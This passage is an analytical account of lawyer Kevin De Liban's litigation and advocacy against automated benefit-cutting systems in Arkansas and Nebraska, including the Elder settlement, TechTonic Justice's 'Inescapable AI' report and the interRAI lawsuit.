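Legal Aid sued for Elder in May 2019, and DHS restored her care three days later. Restoring care had ended the first federal case for Bradley Ledgerwood, but this time Legal Aid had also asked for money for the harm already done, and restoring Elder's care could not resolve that claim.

Damages are hard to win in a benefits case. Sovereign immunity shields the state from paying for past harm, so Legal Aid sued Cindy Gillespie, then the head of DHS, and other senior officials personally. Qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. Supervisors are also not liable just because their staff break the rules, so Legal Aid had to show that these officials had set the policy, or had known of the problem and failed to fix it.

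Legal Aid supported the lawsuit by attaching dozens of old emails in which its lawyers had complained to DHS about similar cuts and asked for a procedure to prevent more. TechTonic Justice counts more than 20 separate warnings.

The cuts continued after Elder sued. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, lost nine of her 33 weekly hours of care in December 2019, although she had appealed two weeks earlier and ticked a box asking to keep her care. De Liban wrote in her complaint that she was missing about one meal a day and lying for hours in urine-soaked clothes. At least six other people had the same problem, and DHS restored their care only after a Legal Aid lawyer contacted it. Dearmore sued in February 2020, and Benjamin Taylor of Fayetteville, who had cracked a rib in a fall after losing care, joined the same year.

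The officials asked Judge Kristine Baker to dismiss the case, and she refused. Her ruling more likely dates from March 2021 than from March 2022, the date given in press reports, because Justia's *2022 Eighth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* (2022) lists the officials' appeal against it under a 2021 docket number.

On 9 December 2022 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states, upheld her decision. It held that Medicaid recipients had a clearly established right to a specific explanation of a cut, rejecting the officials' argument that the law did not clearly require so much detail, according to Midpage's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022). The judges also let the plaintiffs seek changes to DHS's procedures, because DHS would reassess people every year under the same system. But the ruling was based only on the plaintiffs' allegations, and the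 officials could raise qualified immunity again after the evidence was gathered.

In July 2023 Baker approved a settlement in which DHS agreed to pay $460,000, with $120,000 going to each plaintiff and $100,000 to Legal Aid for fees and costs. DHS also agreed to improve its notices and to give people 35 days to appeal instead of 30. Anyone who appeals a cut in time now keeps their care unless they opt out, whereas previously they had to ask to keep it. De Liban called this "one less hurdle to jump through", according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*. This change would not have helped Dearmore, who did ask. DHS also promised to meet Legal Aid every quarter and report how many timely appeals it has received. That may matter more for someone like her, because it should make another breakdown easier to notice.

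The case ended in a settlement, and no court ever found that Gillespie or anyone else at DHS had violated the plaintiffs' rights. The National Consumer Law Center's biography of De Liban overstates the result when it credits him with holding state officials "personally liable". The officials lost an early attempt to end the case, and their department then agreed to pay. The settlement also did not change the assessment, so people whom it wrongly found ineligible still had to win an appeal.

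The appeal ruling may matter for longer than the money. Unlike the work-requirements judgments, it still stands as precedent, and officials in the Eighth Circuit will find it harder to claim that they did not know what due process required. People who lose Medicaid without a proper explanation in Nebraska or Iowa, two states in the circuit that started the new work requirements early, could cite the ruling.

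### Advising other lawyers

The first home-care case had also brought De Liban to the attention of people who study technology. In October 2018, the month the old formula came back into use, he spoke at a symposium held by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York that studies the social effects of AI. He later advised advocates in other states and abroad.

Watching for algorithms became a routine part of Legal Aid's work. In the unemployment cases of 2020, the firm knew the state had told a reporter that it was using an algorithm to process claims. Hawkins called that "a red flag" in an interview with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

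In 2022 De Liban co-founded the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a website for people fighting harmful technology in public benefits. He developed it with Elizabeth Edwards and David Machledt of the National Health Law Program and a team from Upturn, a nonprofit that researches technology and inequality. Upturn's *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub* explains that advocates often learn about a new system only when it is already cutting people off. The founders wanted advocates to step in earlier. De Liban had learned of the home-care formula that way in 2016, when it was already cutting people off.

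A lawyer who suspects a computer system is behind a cut to a client's benefits can start with the Hub's guide, Upturn's *Advocates' Guide to Automated Notices*. It shows how to work back from the contents of a letter to the likely fault in the system that produced it, and then to where a fix would do most good. The lawyer can then look for a similar dispute in the Hub's collection of case studies. One is about an algorithm that advocates in Missouri stopped before it took effect, another is about Arkansas, and a third is about getting Social Security errors corrected faster. Each gives contact details for the advocates involved, according to Upturn's *Case Study Library*. For a legal aid lawyer with a full caseload and no technical training, an hour on the phone with someone who has already questioned a software vendor in court is probably more useful than any guide.

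It is hard to tell how much difference the Hub has made. Some of the praise for the Arkansas campaign comes from Emily Paul and Emma Weil, who helped build the Hub at Upturn and later co-wrote *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, which cites Arkansas as an example.

The founders were also wary of treating every cut as a technology problem. They warn that technology cannot fix an underfunded programme, and that arguing about software can distract from the policy behind it. Elder's case shows how technical and administrative problems can get mixed up. An algorithm helped decide that she was ineligible, but she lost her care before her appeal because DHS had assigned no one to check which appeals had arrived on time.

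## Founding and leading TechTonic Justice, 2024 to 2026

De Liban told the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar that by 2024 he had fought automated decisions in housing, employment and schooling as well as Medicaid, and that nobody was putting resources into fighting them "from the ground level up". He thought the existing organisations concerned with AI could neither help people through the immediate harm nor build enough political power to prevent it.

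De Liban had co-founded the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub two years earlier, so "nobody" is too strong. But the Hub was mainly a website, and a lawyer who found a useful guide there still had to bring the case. Leaving Legal Aid may also have given De Liban more freedom to lobby and organise, though he does not mention this. Congress restricts both activities by programmes that take Legal Services Corporation money, and a separate nonprofit without that money faces fewer limits.

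TechTonic Justice launched in November 2024. In the early 2025 article *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans*, De Liban asked for more philanthropic support for this kind of work. The organisation is small. In June 2025 it was looking for an experienced attorney and an operations manager, and in August it advertised for a sixth staff member, a digital manager on $75,000 to $95,000 a year. Kolhatkar introduced De Liban as its founder and president in mid-2026, and he appears to still hold both titles.

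### What it does for a legal aid office

With only six people, TechTonic Justice cannot represent many clients across the country, so it works mostly through local legal aid offices. In an April 2026 podcast from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a public policy research centre in New York, De Liban explained the obstacles those offices face.

De Liban said that when a nurse cuts someone's care, a lawyer can simply ask the nurse whether she visited the person last year, whether the person's condition has improved and, if not, what justifies the cut. When software makes the cut, the lawyer first has to realise that software was involved, then get the code, which the vendor may try to keep secret as intellectual property. In Arkansas the code ran to 22 single-spaced pages, and De Liban had no background in computer science or statistics. The lawyer also needs a witness to explain the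 system to the judge, testimony on how it treated her client, and possibly more testimony on why the result was unreasonable. De Liban said he lost many individual cases because judges felt unable to disagree with the computer's output.

TechTonic Justice helps at each of these stages. It trains legal aid lawyers to identify, investigate and challenge automated decisions, and supports them directly when they sue. It also prepares material for community groups and helps them organise against a system, as De Liban and his colleagues did in Arkansas with workshops and videos. One guide listed in its *Resources* is for people who suspect that a computer played a part in a decision about them, because landlords, employers and officials seldom tell them.

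Another guide gives nonprofits and government agencies five pages of questions to ask before adopting AI themselves, which boards, funders or vendors often press them to do. In September 2025 De Liban published *Rethinking the Loop* with Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. It deals with the common assurance that a "human in the loop", a person who checks the computer's output, will catch its mistakes. De Liban had good reason to doubt this, because the nurses in the loop in Arkansas could not change the hours.

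### The 92 million figure

TechTonic Justice published its first report, *Inescapable AI*, the month it launched. Its central claim is that essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States have some basic part of their lives decided by AI. "Low-income" means below 200 per cent of the federal poverty line, or about $30,000 a year for a single person and $62,000 for a family of four in 2024. The organisation built the claim from separate counts of people "exposed" to AI in each area of life.

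| Area | Low-income people exposed | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million | Eligibility, home care, approval of treatment |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 42 million | Eligibility, fraud detection |
| Housing | 39.8 million | Background checks on tenants |
| Work | 32.4 million low-wage workers | Hiring, monitoring, gig workers' pay |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million | Approval of treatment |
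| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for over-65s) | 16.5 million | Approval of treatment |
| Schools | 13.25 million | Predicting dropout or crime |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million | Eligibility, enforcement of asset limits |
| Language services | 5 million | Translation in offices, clinics and courts |
| Domestic violence | 2 million | Police assessments of risk |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 million | Eligibility, identity checks, fraud detection |
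| Child welfare | 72,000 | Predicting neglect |

These counts add up to about 266 million, nearly three times the number of low-income people, so the same people appear in several rows. The three health insurance rows alone total 120 million, more than the headline figure of 92 million. Some people have both Medicaid and a Medicare plan, and some Medicaid recipients probably earn more than the report's cut-off. But if AI plays a part in nearly all Medicaid and private insurance, health insurance accounts for most of the headline figure even without housing or work.

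TechTonic Justice's counts measure exposure to AI, which is a much weaker claim than harm. A woman who gets her food assistance within a day counts as exposed, and so does a woman whom the state falsely accuses of fraud. The organization follows each count with a list of harms that people suffer "as a result", but does not estimate how many people suffer them. Its Social Security count also includes planned uses of AI. The size of a count is a poor guide to how severe the harm is. For example, the smallest number in the table is for child welfare, where a wrong prediction could contribute to a child being separated from her parents.

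The figure depends just as heavily on the definition of AI. TechTonic Justice acknowledges using a broad definition, and treats today's AI as a continuation of decades of automation and algorithms. If the term covered only machine learning, the counts for Medicaid and food assistance would presumably be much lower, since much of the software in those programmes applies rules that people wrote.

De Liban has a reasonable case for the broad definition of AI. The Arkansas formula was a flowchart, and it took away people's care as effectively as a neural network could have. On the Rockefeller podcast he called it "something we would now definitely call AI". The other guest was Mila Gascó-Hernandez, research director of the Center for Technology in Government at the University at Albany. She said the algorithms in *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks' well-known book on computerised welfare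 systems, were "not even AI based". The distinction matters little to a lawyer choosing which systems to challenge, but the figure is misleading for someone who reads the headline and thinks of ChatGPT. "Automated systems" would have been a clearer term.

De Liban's claim on the podcast was more modest than the report's. He said that in most states at least one of Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance has a component that would qualify as AI. The report's counts for Medicaid and food assistance are close to the total enrolment of both programmes, which would be accurate only if both used AI in nearly every state. He was speaking off the cuff and may have been cautious. Still, it seems safer to read 92 million as the number of people such systems could affect.

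According to a summary in The Nation's *We All Hate AI* (April 2026), the report also argues that governments bring in AI to cut costs under the guise of making sure that only the "right" people get help.

### The Nebraska suit

TechTonic Justice's Nebraska case closely resembled the Arkansas case that had made De Liban well known. On 1 July 2025 the state's Department of Health and Human Services (DHHS) began using questionnaires from interRAI, the group behind the Arkansas sorting rules, to set Medicaid budgets for people with developmental disabilities who live outside institutions. DHHS made the change because nobody was updating the old questionnaire any more and the state already used interRAI's tools for other disabled and elderly people. A single tool would also save money and spare people repeated assessments, according to Nebraska DHHS's *interRAI Assessment Information*.

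An assessor's answers produce a score called a case-mix index, which determines the person's funding tier. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that a score from 0.76 to 1.23 falls in the intermediate tier and a score just above that falls in the high tier.

Nicholas Bessey had been in the high tier for 14 years. In September 2025 DHHS wrote to his sister and guardian, Angela Bessey, that his level would be "Intermediate" and that it "has not changed". The letter gave no dollar amount. But his yearly budget was being cut by 35 per cent, from about $194,000 to $126,000, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026).

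She asked for a hearing and pointed out wrong answers in the assessment, including ones about his medications, his health conditions and the help he needs with meals. Tony Green, the DHHS director responsible for the programme, upheld the cut five days after the hearing. He ruled that she had not shown that correcting any of the answers would change the funding level. She probably could not have shown this because, according to her lawyers, DHHS has never published how it turns answers into a tier.

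Curt Safranek's son had also dropped from the high tier to the intermediate one, with a score of 1.23, a hundredth of a point short of the high tier. Safranek listed 49 issues and errors, and DHHS corrected several answers, but the score did not change and he lost his challenge.

Legal Aid of Nebraska filed the amended petition on 19 March 2026. On 8 May, it announced the suit in *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026), together with TechTonic Justice, the National Health Law Program and Nebraska Appleseed, a local advocacy group. Only Legal Aid of Nebraska's lawyers signed the petition, so TechTonic Justice was presumably supporting them in the background, which is how it says it intends to work.

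The main claims are that:

- the letter did not explain the cut, which violates due process;
- DHHS keeps its criteria secret, so nobody can check or dispute a result;
- DHHS adopted the scoring standards without the public hearing that Nebraska requires for a new rule;
- state law calls for an "objective assessment process", and nobody can tell whether a secret process is objective.

Most of this resembles the Arkansas litigation, where plaintiffs won on the claim about explanations, lost in federal court on the claim about missing standards, and stopped the formula for a few months with the claim about rulemaking. The claim about explanations again looks strongest, because DHHS told the family that nothing had changed, and the federal appeals court that covers Nebraska held in 2022 that Medicaid recipients have a right to a specific explanation of a cut.

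The rulemaking claim could have a wider effect, because the petition asks the court to stop DHHS from using the tool on anyone until it adopts proper rules. DHHS could reply that Nebraska exempts internal guidance, forms and instructions from rulemaking. The court may then have to decide whether a scoring method that sets someone's budget is merely an instruction to staff. If DHHS loses, it can hold the hearing and adopt the same method, as Arkansas did.

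None of these claims depends on the questionnaire being AI. When the four groups announced the suit, Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program said the state owes people the same process whether it uses "sophisticated software or a pen and paper". De Liban said more broadly that people lose their health care, go without food or cannot pay their bills wherever such technologies are in use.

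That leaves out the people who gained. Of roughly 3,400 Nebraskans already receiving these services, about a quarter moved up a tier or more and nearly 600, or 17 per cent, moved down. DHHS also says that 717 more people have been able to get services since the change. De Liban's account of Arkansas also leaves out those who gained. The relief sought in the petition, however, covers both groups. The court would reverse the cuts and let those who gained keep their increases.

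Nebraska's DHHS has defended the tool and made some concessions. In *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026), it stressed that more than 80 per cent of people had kept or increased their funding. This is true, but it does not address Bessey's complaint that he cannot find out why his funding was cut. Appeals have not helped much either. By the end of January 2026, DHHS had closed 107 appeals without reversing any decisions, though it says some families withdrew after it adjusted their assessments before the hearing.

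In April state legislators required a supervisor to review every assessment that lowers someone's tier. On 18 August Nebraska DHHS announced a $420,000 outside review by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, chosen without competitive bidding (*DHHS Partners with Independent Third Party to Evaluate interRAI Implementation*, 2026). Thirteen days later DHHS said it would put the work out to open tender.

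The most serious technical complaint came in September from Carol Salber and Tori Sorensen, two parents who are mental health professionals. They told a state advisory committee that officials had made typing errors when copying interRAI's case-mix table, and that such errors could give one person nearly $68,000 too much and another $68,000 too little, according to Bamer (2026), in *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*. DHHS said it would look into this. If the parents are right, this would be the second time that families had caught a state implementing interRAI's method incorrectly.

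Parents also objected that the tool lowers funding for people who live with their families, because it counts relatives' unpaid care as support. Green refused to pause the cuts during the outside review, and he does not expect its results until spring 2027. Reyes (2026) reported in *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations* that the Disability Alliance of Nebraska asked Governor Jim Pillen in October to replace two top health officials.

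The court does not seem to have ruled yet, since the National Health Law Program's case page, *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*, lists no decision. According to the petition, filing it suspends Green's order, so Bessey should keep his old budget while he waits.

### A ban on decisions about people's lives

De Liban wants stricter limits on AI than the Nebraska court could order. On the Rockefeller podcast, he said that AI should not make key decisions about people's lives and that denying someone health care is not a legitimate use of it. He is concerned with systems in use today rather than "future robot overlords".

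When the host asked whether AI could at least assist with such decisions, De Liban said this was "more defensible" if the result was an approval, because people who are wrongly refused bear the burden of fighting back. They have to discover the system, understand it and prove it wrong, usually while going without what they applied for. He wants to move that burden onto whoever uses the system. Where the law still allows AI, he thinks those using it should have to show in advance that it does more good than harm and disclose enough for others to correct its mistakes. He also wants continuing oversight, an easy way to switch the system off, and fines large enough to deter people from taking the risk.

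The line between approvals and denials works well for a yes-or-no question such as eligibility, but it is harder to apply to a formula that divides up a budget. In Nebraska it would presumably mean letting the tool raise people's funding and leaving any cut to a person. Green rejected something close to this in September, saying the state could not afford to keep granting increases while it paused reductions. De Liban could reply that the state should then find more money, or make the cuts openly and defend them. He thinks governments often use AI to make cuts that they could not otherwise get away with. But under his proposal, officials would still have to decide who gets less.

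Gascó-Hernandez objected that people make mistakes too, and that getting rid of AI would not make the decisions better. De Liban accepted that caseworkers have often been racist, sexist or prejudiced against disabled people, but said human error was still "actually better". He argued that a bad caseworker affects the 20 or 60 people whose cases she handles, while a bad system can affect tens of thousands at once, and that a caseworker's mistakes are much easier to prove.

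His second reason is the better one, and his record of lost hearings supports it. The argument from scale supports both sides. A faulty formula harms everyone at once, but a lawyer who exposes the fault can also get it fixed for everyone, as happened with the diabetes error in Arkansas. By contrast, sixty prejudiced caseworkers would require sixty investigations. Secrecy made the Arkansas and Nebraska systems so hard to challenge, and a state could publish its scoring rules and still use the formula.

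Gascó-Hernandez objected more broadly that the effects of AI depend on the institutions around it. She said Americans have historically been wary of government and regulate lightly, whereas Europeans accept a larger role for the state and treat data protection as a right. She therefore thought it wrong to conclude from American experience that AI in government always does harm. She added that many officials she works with in New York know the risks, and run assessments and small pilots before they deploy anything widely. She also favours involving residents in the decisions, and mentioned a public library in Queens that had brought residents and officials together to agree on guidelines for the government's use of AI.

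De Liban said that American history was "precisely why this is so dangerous". Because the country has a long record of racism and hostility to the poor, he expects governments and companies to use AI in the same spirit, whatever it could do in theory. In his example, AI lets eight workers in a government office do the work of ten. The other two could spend their time helping the public, but he expects the government to cut their jobs. Even if AI led to better medicine, he thinks an insurer's AI would deny poor patients the new treatment.

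The two disagree less than it appears. Both think institutions decide how a government will use AI, and De Liban's pessimism is mostly about the United States, where all his clients have lived. Gascó-Hernandez's evidence from New York concerns officials' intentions and precautions, and she did not claim these had yet protected anyone from a wrongful cut. De Liban's evidence is of actual harm, but it comes from cases that reached a legal aid lawyer, and people whom a system serves well have no reason to call one.
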